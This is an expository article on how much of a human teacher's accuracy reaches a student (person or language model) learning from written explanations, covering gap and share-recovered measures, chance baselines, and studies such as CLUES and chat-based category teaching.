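# Learning from human-written explanations: how much of a teacher's accuracy reaches the student model

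## How transfer from teacher to student is measured

Learning from explanations means learning a task from a description of how to do it, either instead of many solved examples or alongside them. A person, called the teacher, writes the description. The student, either another person or a machine-learning model, reads it and attempts the task. Researchers mostly choose tasks with a checkable right answer so that they can score both and see how much of the teacher's accuracy the student reaches.

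For *CLUES*, a benchmark of classification tasks on tables, Menon, Ghosh and Srivastava (2022) hired crowd workers as teachers and showed each of them 15 or 16 labelled examples. In the mushroom task, each row describes one mushroom, with columns such as odour, spore colour and stalk surface, and a last column that labels it poisonous or edible. One sentence written for the task is "Mushrooms with pungent or foul odors are poisonous". Another is that mushrooms are mostly edible if the stalk is smooth above the ring. A second group of crowd workers, the students, then had to sort new mushrooms using only a teacher's sentences.

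The two sentences are not enough to classify every mushroom in the published sample correctly. One mushroom has a pungent smell and a smooth stalk, so the sentences give conflicting answers and the student has to decide which to follow. The mushroom is poisonous, as its smell indicates. Another has no smell, a green spore print and a smooth stalk. A student who follows the text will call it edible, but it is also poisonous.

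Both sentences are task-level explanations: each makes a claim about a whole category, and a student can apply it to any mushroom. An instruction names the task, for instance by asking whether a given mushroom is poisonous or edible, but gives no help with the answer. An example-level explanation concerns one item only. Hase and Bansal (2022), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, define it as what a person would reply to the question "why does data point x have label y?" In one of their examples, the task is to pick out the names of people in a passage about Ada Lovelace, and the explanation points out that engines are not people and that June is a date here. The distinction is not strict, since the same explanation also includes a general rule, that not all capitalised things are names. A new item comes without an example-level explanation, so the student has to use what it learned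 from the explanations of earlier items.

### Gap, baseline and share recovered

The simplest measure is the teacher-student gap, the teacher's accuracy minus the student's accuracy on the same kind of test items. In CLUES, the teachers averaged 64% and the human students 55%, a gap of 9 percentage points. This comparison is direct because the people who wrote the explanations also took a test. If a study compares the student with a different expert, or never scores a human, the comparison is indirect and the gap is at best an estimate.

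The gap leaves out how much of the student's 55% came free. A student who had read nothing would still get some items right by guessing. Subtracting chance accuracy, the accuracy of guessing without knowledge of the task, from both scores gives the share recovered:

share recovered = (student accuracy − chance) / (teacher accuracy − chance)

The share of the teacher's advantage over chance that reaches the student depends on the chance level. If the teacher scores 64% and the student 55%, the share is 5/14, or 36%, when chance is 50%, but 15/24, or 63%, when chance is 40%. CLUES mixes 26 two-label tasks with 10 that have more labels, so no single chance level applies to its average scores.

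A share of 1 means that the student matched the teacher, and 0 means that it did no better than random guessing. Values above 1 or below 0 are possible. Research on game-playing programs uses a ratio of the same form. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) gives the human-normalized score as the program's score minus a random player's, divided by the absolute difference between the human's score and the random player's. The absolute value matters when the teacher scores below chance. If the teacher scores 40% and the student 45% on a task where chance is 50%, the share without the absolute value is +50%, which looks like a moderate success even though both scored below chance. The ratio is also very sensitive when the teacher is barely above chance. If the teacher scores 52% on the same task, each one-point change in the student's score changes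 the share by 50 percentage points.

Share recovered is easy to confuse with two other ratios. The improvement-over-chance index uses perfect accuracy in place of the teacher's accuracy, so the student at 55% scores 10% on it when chance is 50%. Performance gap recovered comes from experiments in which a strong model trains on a weaker model's labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) defines 0 on this scale as the weak teacher's accuracy and 1 as the accuracy the strong student would reach if it trained on the true labels. A student that matches its teacher's accuracy therefore scores 0 on performance gap recovered but 100% on share recovered.

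Chance accuracy is also a poor estimate of how well a particular student would do without the explanation. A person who has picked mushrooms, or a language model trained on text that includes field guides, may already do well. Researchers therefore measure a no-explanation baseline by testing or training the same student without the text. Subtracting this baseline from the student's accuracy with the text gives the improvement due to the explanation.

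### Which guesser sets the chance level

Chance accuracy depends on how the guesser is assumed to guess. In a task with two labels where a share p of the items is positive, a guesser who flips a fair coin is right half the time, whatever p is. A guesser who knows the base rate and says "positive" with probability p, without looking at the item, is right on p² + (1 − p)² of the items, where the first term counts the positives guessed as positive and the second counts the negatives guessed as negative. A guesser who always gives the more common label scores the larger of p and 1 − p, which is the majority-class baseline.

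| Guessing rule | Mushrooms (p = 0.48) | p = 0.3 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (coin flip) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Base rate | 50% | 58% | 82% |
| Majority class | 52% | 70% | 90% |

The mushroom column uses the full data set, which has 8,124 items, 48.2% of them poisonous, according to its documentation, *Mushroom Database* (1987). Because the classes are nearly balanced, the choice of baseline hardly matters there. It matters much more at p = 0.1. If the teacher scores 95% and the student 91%, the student recovers 91% of the teacher's gain over a coin flip, 69% of its gain over the base-rate guesser and 20% of its gain over always choosing the majority class.

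Schlottmann (1989), in *A BASIC program for classification analysis using proportional and maximum chance estimates*, gives an invented example in which a procedure beats one baseline and loses to another. The procedure sorts 314 people into 30 with organic brain syndrome, 75 psychiatric patients and 209 normal controls, and gets 63.7% right. Guessing in proportion to the base rates would get 51%, a difference far too large to attribute to luck, but calling everybody normal would get 66.6%. Following earlier work, Schlottmann advises using the base-rate figure when the groups are nearly equal in size and the majority figure when they differ a lot. He also notes that the procedure found 20 of the 30 brain-syndrome cases, while the majority rule finds none. If the rare label is the one that matters, as tends to be the case when the label is "poisonous", a student can be less accurate than the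 majority-class baseline and still have learned something useful.

Evaluations of language models usually take uniform random guessing as the baseline. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, argue that this baseline is too low when the test set is small and researchers report the best of many prompts. They replace it with the expected best score among as many random guessers as there are prompts. On a two-label test of 20 items, the best of ten random guessers scores about 67% on average. Across six models and 16 tasks, more than a fifth of the results that beat the ordinary baseline did not beat the stricter one. The same correction applies to a study that tries ten teachers' explanations on a small test set and reports the best result.

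### Where accuracy goes missing

The first limit is what the teacher knows. *Mushroom Database* reports that a short rule, which calls a mushroom poisonous unless it smells of almond, anise or nothing, is 98.52% accurate on the mushroom data and misses 120 poisonous mushrooms. Adding green spore prints to the rule raises its accuracy to 99.41%. The crowd worker's sentence names pungent and foul odours but leaves out creosote, fishy, musty and spicy ones. Someone who has looked at only 16 mushrooms may not have come across one with a fishy odour.

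The teacher may instead have met a fishy mushroom and not mentioned it, in which case the loss occurs when the teacher puts knowledge into words. The text alone cannot show which happened, but the teacher's own test can. If the teacher classifies fishy mushrooms correctly and the explanation omits them, the teacher knew more than they wrote. Experts seem to leave out a great deal. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the neck, and compared what they said with a full list of steps compiled with other surgeons. On average, the three omitted 71% of the clinical knowledge steps, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In separate interviews, structured prompting raised the share of steps they described from 44% to 66%. The sample was small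 and the experts were speaking, not writing, so the exact percentages should not be applied to written text, but the omissions are large.

Then the student has to understand the text. "Mostly edible" could mean 95% of the time or 60%, and a student who assumes 95% when the true figure is 60% will rely too much on the smooth stalk. Menon and colleagues found that models gained almost nothing from explanations containing words like "mostly". Finally, the student has to apply the text reliably, including to items on which two sentences conflict. A person may get bored and skip a column, and a model may follow the rule on some rows but fall back on its own associations on others.

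The teacher-student gap measures only the accuracy lost after the teacher's own lack of knowledge is accounted for. What the teacher doesn't know lowers both scores, so a teacher at 55% and a student at 54% have a tiny gap even though both have achieved very little.

### How a student can beat the teacher

A student can also become more accurate than its teacher, and the most obvious reason is prior knowledge. On the tic-tac-toe task in CLUES, the students' accuracy was about 13% higher than the average teacher's; Menon and colleagues suspect that people could solve the task by common sense and hardly needed the explanations. Work on models that learn from a weaker model's labels suggests something similar. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses the example of a student with 60% accuracy that reaches 75% after training on the answers of a teacher with 70%.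 The paper proposes complementary knowledge as the explanation, meaning that each model gets right some of what the other gets wrong. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows in a mathematical model that a student can learn easy, task-specific features from its teacher and use its own broader pre-training for harder features that the teacher cannot capture. These teachers supplied labels, not text, so this is indirect evidence about explanations, though the mechanism seems unlikely to depend on labels in particular.

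The second reason is steadier application, and the evidence for it predates language models. Psychologists fitted a simple weighted sum to reproduce an expert's past judgments, then used the formula in place of the expert. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that such formulas beat 26 of 29 clinical psychologists at distinguishing neurosis from psychosis using personality-test scores. On average, the experts' predictions correlated .28 with the true diagnosis, and the formulas built from their judgments correlated .31. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) reviewed eleven such comparisons across several fields and found the formula more accurate in eight, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two.

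In Dawes's tests, a formula modelled on an expert's judgments helped because it used the right variables, in the right direction, and added them up the same way every time. Formulas with random weights, constrained only to push each variable in the right direction, correlated .30 with the diagnosis. Formulas with equal weights correlated .34, better than both the random-weight formulas and the formula modelled on the expert. This is mildly encouraging for written explanations, since people can put a cue like "foul smell, poisonous" in a sentence, though not fine weightings. But consistency helps only if the cues are sound, because a student that consistently applies a bad cue repeats the teacher's mistake every time. Armstrong describes 15 psychiatrists predicting which of 40 patients would become violent. They treated suspiciousness as a warning sign, but it had no relation to the actual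 assaults.

The remaining reason is pooling. If three teachers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 78% of the time, and a student who reads all three can in principle do as well. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on records of human chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, ran a cleaner test with invented facts. Each of 100 simulated experts was right about only 20% of the facts, independently of the others. A small language model trained on all their writing answered over 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer.

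That result depends on the teachers' errors being independent, and real teachers often share misconceptions. When they do, voting fails, and the student needs something else, such as experts who write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues also describe a third route, in which the student combines facts from two teachers to answer a question that neither could. A student that has learned from five teachers should therefore be compared with the best of them, because beating their average is a much weaker result.

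### Two separate questions

Any study of this kind invites two questions. Did the student match the teacher? And did the explanation add anything over the no-explanation baseline? The answers can come apart completely. A student at 90% under a teacher at 90% has recovered everything, but if the same student scores 90% without the text, the teacher contributed nothing. A student who climbs from 50% to 60% under a teacher at 90% has learned something real and is still a long way off. (Some researchers ask instead how often the student gives the teacher's answer, right or wrong, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) calls simulation accuracy.)

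Hase and Bansal give two reasons why an explanation might not help a language model: it may already have the knowledge from pre-training, or it may be able to work out everything it needs from the labelled examples. To rule out the first, they built an artificial task. The model sees a sequence of 20 integers and must say which of two particular integers occurs more often. An arbitrary code at the start of the sequence determines which two to count, so pre-training doesn't help. A model that could look up explanations from its training data got over 98% right, about 37 points more than the same classifier without them. With ten times as many labelled examples, the classifier alone reached only 87%. The experiment clearly shows that explanations can add something beyond the labels, but it doesn't measure how much of a teacher's accuracy reaches the student, because a program generated the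 explanations and there was no human teacher to score.

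## People teaching invented categories in conversation

Invented categories also rule out prior knowledge in experiments with people, since nobody knows in advance what makes a creature a "morseth". Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019) used such categories in *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet* and gave teacher and student the same test, so their results can be compared directly.

The researchers recruited 224 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paired each teacher with a student. Each pair played five rounds, each with a new category and nonsense name. The categories consisted of cartoon flowers, bugs, birds, fish or trees with five to seven yes-or-no features, such as whether a bug has wings. A logical rule determined which creatures belonged. Some rules depended on a single feature, some required several features together (a conjunction), some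 could be met by any one of several features (a disjunction), and two other types mixed "and" with "or". The researchers made two versions of each of the five rule types for each of the five kinds of creature, giving 50 categories, and about ten pairs attempted each one.

The teacher first clicked on each of 50 creatures in a grid to find out whether it belonged to the category. The teacher and student could then write whatever they liked in a chat room. Only the student could end the chat, so the teacher could not rush through it. Afterwards, both sorted the same 50 new creatures, separately and without seeing their messages. Each player's score was the number of creatures they picked correctly minus the number they picked wrongly. The bonus in cents was the sum of both scores, so teachers had a reason to teach well.

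### A gap of five points

Students were on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers (95% interval 2.7 to 8.2), a small loss for people who had never seen a labelled creature. The share of a teacher's advantage over chance that a student recovers varies with the category, because Chopra and colleagues define chance as guessing at the base rate, which differs between categories. If a quarter of the creatures belong to the category, chance is 62.5%. A student 5.3 points behind the teacher then recovers 84% of the advantage if the teacher scored 95%, but only 58% if the teacher scored 75%.

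More accurate teachers tended to have more accurate students, with a correlation of 0.88 across the 50 category averages and 0.60 across individual pairs. These correlations don't prove that the teacher's accuracy caused the student's, since a complicated rule is harder for both people.

Learning a category from the chat also took an average of 57 seconds less than learning it from the creatures. For the chat, the researchers counted only the time people spent typing messages about the category, which leaves out any pauses in which the student read or thought without typing. They warn that the comparison depends on the design, because teachers had to click on all 50 creatures and may have spent some of that time clicking rather than learning.

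### Students repeat their teachers' mistakes

Each student and their teacher answered questions about the same 50 creatures and disagreed on 11.1 of them on average. Students disagreed with other teachers of the same category on an average of 13.5 creatures, and with teachers picked at random from the whole experiment on 19.9.

These counts include shared mistakes, because every answer is yes or no and two people who are both wrong about an item therefore agree about it. If the rule is "purple petals or thorns" and a teacher has noticed only the petals, the student will leave out flowers that have thorns but no purple petals, as the teacher does, and will disagree about them with any teacher who found the whole rule. If students picked up only the correct part of what they heard and made their own random errors elsewhere, they would have no reason to share a particular teacher's errors. The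 figure for other teachers of the same category is the important one because it holds the rule's difficulty constant.

Part of the difference between 11.1 and 13.5 could still have a cause other than students copying their teachers' mistakes. Suppose half the teachers know the rule perfectly and half flip a coin, and every student is as accurate as their teacher but makes independent errors. A student would then disagree with their own teacher on 12.5 creatures on average and with a randomly chosen one on 18.75, even though no student copied a mistake. The counts therefore don't show how many errors students copied from their teachers and how many they made because the explanation was vague. Some copying is still very likely, since the students had no other source for correcting a wrong rule.

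Disagreement was lower in categories where teachers were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.75. Chopra and colleagues treat the teachers' average accuracy as a stand-in for their confidence and conclude that confident teachers communicate their views better. But the correlation could also arise because two people who get nearly everything right have little to disagree about.

### What teachers wrote, and where it failed

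The gap was much larger for some categories than for others. Teacher and student saw the same kinds of creature, so Chopra and colleagues attribute the variation to how easily people can put different features into words. Where the gap was large, a few teachers had usually chosen odd wording. One described wingless bugs as "like a worm" with a straightened body. Another, whose flowers had purple petals or thorns, wrote of "a flower with sharp edge branches and some tails". Most other teachers used the words "wings" and "thorns". The experiment cannot show whether the odd wording came from confused teachers or from features that are hard to name.

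The students did better than the teachers in ten of the 50 categories. In seven of these, the difference was one or two creatures out of 50. In the other three, a few teachers had explained the rule properly and then done badly on the test, which looks more like a lapse than like students discovering something their teachers had missed.

Teachers mostly wrote general statements. The most common form was the generic sentence, which makes a claim about a category without saying how many members it covers, as in "they have saber teeth". Sentences with a quantifier such as "all", "most" or "some" were the second most common. For single-feature rules, generics made up 35% of the messages about the category and quantified sentences 21%. Quantified sentences were more common than generics only for disjunctions (26% to 21%), presumably because "they have purple petals" is misleading if a flower with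 thorns also qualifies, while "some have purple petals" is fine.

Some teachers listed the creatures they had seen or told the student what to click, but general statements are more useful for a test on new creatures. Chopra and colleagues propose that knowledge builds up over human generations because generics and quantifiers let people pass on generalisations. They did not test whether students learn less when teachers cannot use such sentences, so this remains a hypothesis.

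### When words teach better than demonstrations

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared written messages with demonstrations. In its game, a student steered a character around a map and had eight seconds to collect objects worth plus or minus one point, depending on their colour, shape and whether they were solid or hollow. The teacher saw the values on screen but could not collect anything. After each map, some teachers sent messages, and others replayed the map while the student watched. After ten maps, the student had to give the value of each of the eight possible objects. Student and teacher accuracy can be compared only indirectly, because the teachers were given the values and did not take the test.

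Students averaged −0.09 points on the first map, before any teaching, which is about what they would get by collecting at random. By the tenth map they averaged 3.30. They also saw their net score after every map, so they may have worked out some of the rule themselves. In the first experiment, completed by 208 pairs, students learned less as the rule became more complex, whichever method the teacher used, but the drop was larger with demonstration. A student who watches a teacher collect mostly triangles may decide that triangles are good and everything else is bad. A student who reads "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes" has much less to infer.

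A second experiment, with 284 pairs, tested why words worked. Sumers and colleagues hid colour, shape and fill from some of the teachers, who could then see only where the good and bad objects were. Those who taught in writing had to use messages like "top left the top 2 are negative". Their students learned far less with the more complex of two rules, although these teachers wrote more text. Hiding the features did not harm demonstrations. In three quarters of all demonstrations the teacher simply collected the highest possible score, which doesn't require seeing colours. Written teaching thus depended on the teacher seeing the features that the rule uses. The "sharp edge branches" are perhaps a milder case of the same problem, since that teacher could see the thorns but did not find the word.

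The advantage of words also depends on how much material the teacher can produce. In work summarised by the Santa Fe Institute's *Sharing visual categories through language*, Arseny Moskvichev and co-authors found words and examples equally effective when teachers could produce as much as they wanted, and the two together better than either alone. When teachers could produce only a little, words were more reliable.

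Chopra and colleagues' categories all followed rules that fit in a sentence, but many real categories do not. Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021) told some of their 58 participants the best strategy before they learned to sort items. These instructions greatly improved performance when the best strategy was a simple rule, but made no difference when it was to judge overall similarity by combining features in a way that is hard to describe. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, gives the example of radiologists, who may learn to recognise patterns in mammograms that they struggle to explain. The five-point gap is therefore a poor guide to how well a radiologist could teach by chat.

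### Whether it helps to ask questions

Chopra and colleagues' students could question their teachers. The researchers counted 1,012 informative messages, in which a teacher explained something unprompted, and 1,751 follow-ups, the relevant messages in the exchange afterwards. Nearly two thirds of the discussion of the categories therefore came after the initial explanation. Some follow-ups may have been only "okay", but others let students clear up a strange phrase. Since every pair could chat freely, the counts do not show that students would have done worse without questions. The gap was larger in CLUES, where students had only written sentences. That is consistent with questions helping, but the tasks also differed.

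Sumers and colleagues allowed messages in only one direction, which they name as a limitation because it kept pairs from repairing misunderstandings. Other researchers have varied the interaction, with mixed results. In Tan (2011), *Cultural transmission in the laboratory*, people passed a story down a chain, and the details survived better when people next to each other in the chain could talk. Most listeners asked for clarification or gave other feedback.

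*Cultural transmission in a food preparation task* (Bietti, Bangerter and colleagues, 2019) found no such benefit for a manual skill. Pairs of students made ravioli for ten minutes and then taught the next pair, either face to face or through a recorded video. Teachers said much more when the learners were in the room, yet those learners made no more good ravioli than the ones who watched a video (p = 0.89). Across both conditions, learners did better when their teachers had said more. Bietti and colleagues suspect that people could work out much of what to do from the pasta maker and the ravioli mould.

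An advantage of live teaching need not come from learners' questions, either. In *Social interaction is a catalyst for adult human learning in online contexts*, De Felice, Vigliocco and Hamilton (2021) taught people facts about unusual objects by video call. Participants could interrupt and ask questions in some lessons, and in others they watched a recording of the previous participant's lesson. The 24 people in the first experiment remembered more from the live lessons. The 27 people in the second did so only when the teacher's face was visible. The teacher gave the same information twice in every lesson, so De Felice and colleagues doubt that requests for clarification explain the difference. In *Interbrain coupling during language learning contributes to learning outcomes*, Shamay-Tsoory, Markovich and colleagues (2025) had some teachers of an invented language sit behind a one-way mirror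 and wear earplugs, so that they couldn't see or hear the learner. Their learners answered more slowly in some early tests but were just as accurate as the others. But the lessons followed a fixed script, so even the teachers who could hear the learner had little room to adapt.

In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching*, Chen, Palacci and colleagues found in experiments with 312 adults that teachers choose examples to suit what learners already know and adjust them in response to feedback. In *Explain with, rather than explain to*, Fisher, Rohlfing and colleagues recorded 20 pairs of adults talking about unfamiliar objects. Learners who asked what an object was called tended to remember its name better. This is only a correlation, and keen learners may both ask more and remember more.

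*INTERACT* (Kendapadi, Zaman and colleagues, 2024) most clearly separates the effect of an explanation from the effect of the questions that follow it, using language models as both teacher and student. The teacher was given a text too recent for the student to have seen in training, such as a news story or a film plot, and the student was then quizzed on it. With GPT-4o mini in both roles, the student scored 48% with no help, 74% after five rounds of questions, 79% after a written lesson, and 81% after the lesson plus five rounds of questions. The teacher scored 90% with the text in front of it. Across seven models, questions added 1.6 to 2.8 points after a lesson and 12 to 26 points without one. If people are similar, questions would have added little for students whose teacher wrote "no wings" and a lot for those who read about a worm.

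Other work with models also finds that the benefit depends on the student's starting ability. *Socratic Students* (2025) reports large gains from letting student models question a teacher about mathematics and coding problems that the students could hardly solve at first. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), four models learned mathematics from a teacher's solutions, with or without being able to ask for clarification, and the smallest barely benefited from asking.

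Sometimes the teacher needs the questions more than the student does. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) compared people's own written descriptions of their preferences with interviews conducted by a language model. In a task about emails, the model predicted people's preferences slightly worse with their written descriptions than with no information from them. The paper suggests that people may lack a clear and complete idea of what they want, especially in technical matters.

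## Crowd workers explaining real classification tasks to other people

The teachers in CLUES never met their students, but they could test their explanations on themselves before anyone else read them. They also worked with real data, where there may be no rule that fits every row. Menon and colleagues took 18 of their 36 real-world tasks from the public UCI repository of machine-learning data sets, 7 from the data-science site Kaggle and 11 from tables on Wikipedia. The topics include wine, bank notes, strokes and phishing websites. People in a pilot study struggled to explain tables with more than five or six columns, so the researchers cut most tables to the five columns most informative about the label.

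Nine of the Wikipedia tasks have only about five rows each, and the researchers wrote the explanations for those. Crowd workers explained the other 27 tasks, and all the teachers' scores come from those 27.

### How the explanations were collected

The teachers were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States with approval rates of at least 98%. They first saw examples of good and bad explanations and took a quiz on the difference. A good explanation had to help classify new rows, apply to at least four or five of the rows shown, usually be right, and be in fluent English.

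Each teacher then got 15 or 16 labelled rows and had to write at least two explanations that would help "to teach an AI system" the task. Teachers next took a validation quiz on new rows, after which they could check their answers and revise their explanations. They needed more than half the answers right to continue. Once satisfied, they finalised their explanations and took a test quiz on further rows, with the explanations still on the screen.

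The 133 teachers wrote 318 explanations, with about five teachers per task. Another 59 workers were the students. Three students read each teacher's sentences and a short description of the task, then labelled new rows without having seen any labelled examples. They took about 400 quizzes in total, or roughly seven each. A teacher earned $5.50 per assignment and a student $1.20, with no bonus for accuracy. These teachers therefore lacked the financial reason to take care that teachers had in the chat experiment by Chopra and colleagues, where they earned more when their students did well.

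### What the students had to work with

Screenshots published with the benchmark include a teacher's table and two explanations for the travel-insurance task, which uses an airline passenger's income, age, education, frequent-flyer status and earlier travel abroad to predict whether they bought insurance. Eight of the 16 passengers in the table bought it. The first explanation is that people who have never travelled abroad are more likely to have taken insurance. This is wrong even for the passengers in the table, since 6 of the 13 who had never been abroad bought it, against 2 of the 3 who had. The second is that frequent flyers who earn a million or more are more likely to buy insurance. This is narrowly true of the table, where 3 of these 5 passengers bought it, compared with 5 of the other 11.

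There was not much to find in the table's 16 rows. Four of the passengers are graduates who earn 1.2 million, have never been abroad and don't fly often. Of these, the two aged 28 had insurance and the two aged 29 did not. A teacher who studies such a small table closely may well find a pattern that is only due to chance.

Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Multiple Teachers for Test-Time Adaptation of Language-Guided Classifiers*, print the full set of explanations for six of the crowdsourced tasks. The 31 sentences on travel insurance include one saying that most people who had not travelled abroad had taken insurance, and another saying that most of them had not. A student's belief about the foreign-travel column therefore depended on which teacher they got.

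Other sentences could hardly help anyone, though the teachers may have known more than they wrote. In the bank-note task, where the columns are statistical measurements of the notes, one teacher observed that notes with a negative variance also have a negative entropy, which doesn't distinguish fake notes from real ones. In a task about contraception, one teacher wrote that the wife's education usually determines whether a couple used a long-term method, but didn't write which level of education goes with which method. The researchers had asked for the logic behind each label, but all nine sentences for the car task are about what makes a car acceptable, not what makes one unacceptable.

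Even a clear explanation can be hard to apply. In another published example, the student must label five breast masses as benign or malignant. One explanation is that all masses with a circumscribed margin are benign, and the other is that malignant masses are always irregular in shape, with an assessment between 4 and 5. The third mass is irregular and circumscribed, with an assessment of 5. It is benign under the first explanation, though many readers will think the other explanation conflicts with this. It doesn't, because it does not claim that every irregular mass is malignant. The second mass is oval with an ill-defined margin. It must be benign if malignant masses are always irregular, but a student might easily take the ill-defined margin as a sign of malignancy. A student who applies both explanations strictly labels all five masses benign, while a more casual reader marks one or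 two as malignant.

The explanations were mostly easy to read, with a median reading level of eighth or ninth grade in the US. About half (52%) contained a quantifier such as "most" or "usually", 16% a negation and 15% an explicit "if".

### Whether students found the explanations useful

Students also rated each explanation from 1 ("not helpful") to 4 ("mostly helpful"). A rating of 3 meant the explanation had helped with one prediction, and the average was a little lower, at 2.78. Ratings had almost no relation to the length of the explanation. Teachers' later explanations got slightly higher ratings than their earlier ones.

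These ratings are a weak measure of quality. The students never saw the right answers, so they could judge whether a sentence applied to the rows in front of them but not whether it was true. The sentence about never having travelled abroad is easy to apply to every passenger, so a student might reasonably have given it a 4. The rating scale was also confusing, because the instructions described three points, with 3 meaning "mostly helpful", while the key beside the explanations had four. A student who followed the instructions would have given a 3 where others gave a 4.

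### A gap of nine points

Comparing teachers (64%) directly with students (55%) gives a gap of 9 points, against 5.3 in free chat, but the quizzes were short. The validation quiz and the students' tables have five rows each in the screenshots. If the test quiz was equally short, the teachers' average is based on fewer than 700 answers and the students' on about 2,000, so the gap has a margin of error of at least 4 points either way.

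The teachers averaged 69% on the validation quiz and 64% on the test, but their average could have fallen even if the test was no harder. Only teachers who got more than half the validation rows right could go on, and some of them will have been lucky. On a five-row quiz with two labels, people who flip a coin for each answer pass half the time, and those who pass average 69%. The match with the teachers' validation average is a coincidence, since coin-flippers would average 50% on the next quiz and the teachers averaged 64%. Because this selection inflates the validation average, only the test score is worth comparing with the students'.

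A more serious limitation is that the experiment had no baseline of people working without an explanation. A student may already know that older people have more strokes, and the task description was enough to let them use that knowledge. Some of the 55% must come from such prior knowledge, but the experiment can't show how much.

### Better teachers and better students

To find out whether better teachers had better students, Menon and colleagues subtracted the average teacher's score on a task from each teacher's score, and did the same for the students. This keeps teachers from looking good merely because they got an easy task. The correlation between the adjusted scores was 0.17. Taken at face value, this means that a teacher's relative accuracy accounts for about 3% of the variation in students' relative accuracy, so the choice of teacher hardly matters.

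Short quizzes make the correlation between teachers' and students' accuracy look weaker than it is. Luck on a five-row quiz adds noise with a standard deviation of about 20 points to each score. If true accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 15 points among teachers and among students, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.17. The 15-point figure is a guess, and the true correlation could also be close to zero, because with 133 teachers the margin of error around 0.17 extends almost to zero. Chopra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 across pairs, but they tested people on 50 creatures and did not remove differences in difficulty between categories.

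Across tasks, teachers' average scores and students' average scores had a correlation of 0.48. One reason this figure is higher is that averaging over several people cancels some of the luck in individual scores. The 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.1 to 0.7, because there were only 27 tasks. As in the chat experiment, task difficulty also contributes to the correlation, since a task with five labels is harder for both teachers and students than one with two.

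### The best and the worst teachers

Menon and colleagues also compared the accuracy of the best and worst teacher on each task with the average accuracy of that teacher's students. The best teachers were often close to perfect, but on many tasks their students did much worse. On most tasks, the worst teachers' students did not do significantly better than chance, but they still did better than their teachers.

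The same pattern would appear if all the teachers were equally good, so it doesn't show that experts cannot put their knowledge into words or that students can see through bad advice. If five teachers each have a true accuracy of 64% and each answer five rows, the best of them will score 87% on average and the worst 39%, purely by luck. In 43% of such groups, at least one teacher will get everything right. If every student has a true accuracy of 55%, whoever taught them, the best teacher's students will appear to be 32 points behind their teacher and the worst teacher's students 16 points ahead, although every teacher's true accuracy is 9 points higher than the students'.

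| | Average quiz score of the selected teacher | Students' true accuracy | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five equal teachers | 87% | 55% | 32 points |
| All five | 64% | 55% | 9 points |
| Worst of five equal teachers | 39% | 55% | −16 points |

Real teachers surely differ, so part of the contrast is probably genuine. The published comparison can't show how large that part is, because it used the same quiz to pick the best teacher and to score them. A fairer method would be to pick the best teacher on the validation quiz and compare using only their test score, so that luck in the selection would not affect the comparison. The validation quiz would separate the teachers only roughly, because all of them had passed it.

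The finding about chance is fragile for the same reason. Three students with five rows each give 15 answers per teacher. On a two-label task, they need at least 12 right to score significantly better than chance at the 5% level. Students with a true accuracy of 65% would do that only about one time in six. Some of the worst teachers' explanations may therefore have been moderately useful even though their students didn't score significantly above chance.

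### Tic-tac-toe

On most tasks, the average teacher beat the average student. Menon and colleagues discuss only one exception by name, tic-tac-toe, where the students led by about 13%. The researchers suspect this was because the students used common sense.

The data make this plausible. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Tic-Tac-Toe Endgame* (1991) contains all 958 possible boards at the end of a game in which x moves first, and a board is positive if x has three in a row. Anyone who knows the game and understands what "positive" means can get every board right. None of the twelve explanations that Wei and colleagues print for the task mentions three in a row, and a student would have done well to ignore most of them. Most are about one or two particular squares, such as the claim that an x in the top left corner indicates a negative board, even though x wins by filling squares. One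 teacher thought that the game was usually not over if at least two squares were blank, although every board in the data is a finished game.

But the teachers presumably knew tic-tac-toe too, and they had seen labelled boards, so common sense explains why the students did well but not why the teachers did badly. Perhaps the teachers, given a table of labelled rows and asked for explanations, looked for statistical patterns in single squares, while the students simply looked at the board. Missing columns are a less likely reason. Cutting the table to five squares would have hidden many winning lines, but the twelve sentences mention seven different squares, so the researchers seem to have left this table largely intact.

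Students could also have done well without knowing the rule. In the full data, x wins about 65.3% of the boards (mldata, *View uci-20070111 tic-tac-toe (public)*, 2007), so always answering "positive" would be right that often. This strategy may not have worked on the quizzes if the researchers balanced the labels, as they appear to have done in the travel-insurance table.

The reversal may also be luck. About five teachers and 15 students took the tic-tac-toe quizzes, which had five rows each. The difference between their averages therefore has a standard error of around 11 points, so a 13-point lead is unremarkable, especially for a task picked from 27 for its unusual result. The explanations for tic-tac-toe were certainly poor, but only a longer test could establish whether students outperform their teachers on it.

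### A second test with the best explanations

Menon and colleagues later ran a longer test with people, on the 16 tasks they had set aside for evaluating models. Two workers labeled each of up to 50 rows per task, using explanations from the teacher whose students had scored highest, regardless of the teacher's own score. The workers reached about 70% accuracy.

This test avoids most of the selection problem because new people labelled the rows after the researchers had chosen the teacher. If the first students' high scores had been pure luck, the new workers should have scored closer to the ordinary student average. They reached 70%, which is some evidence that choosing explanations by how well students do with them works. This method takes only a few short quizzes per teacher.

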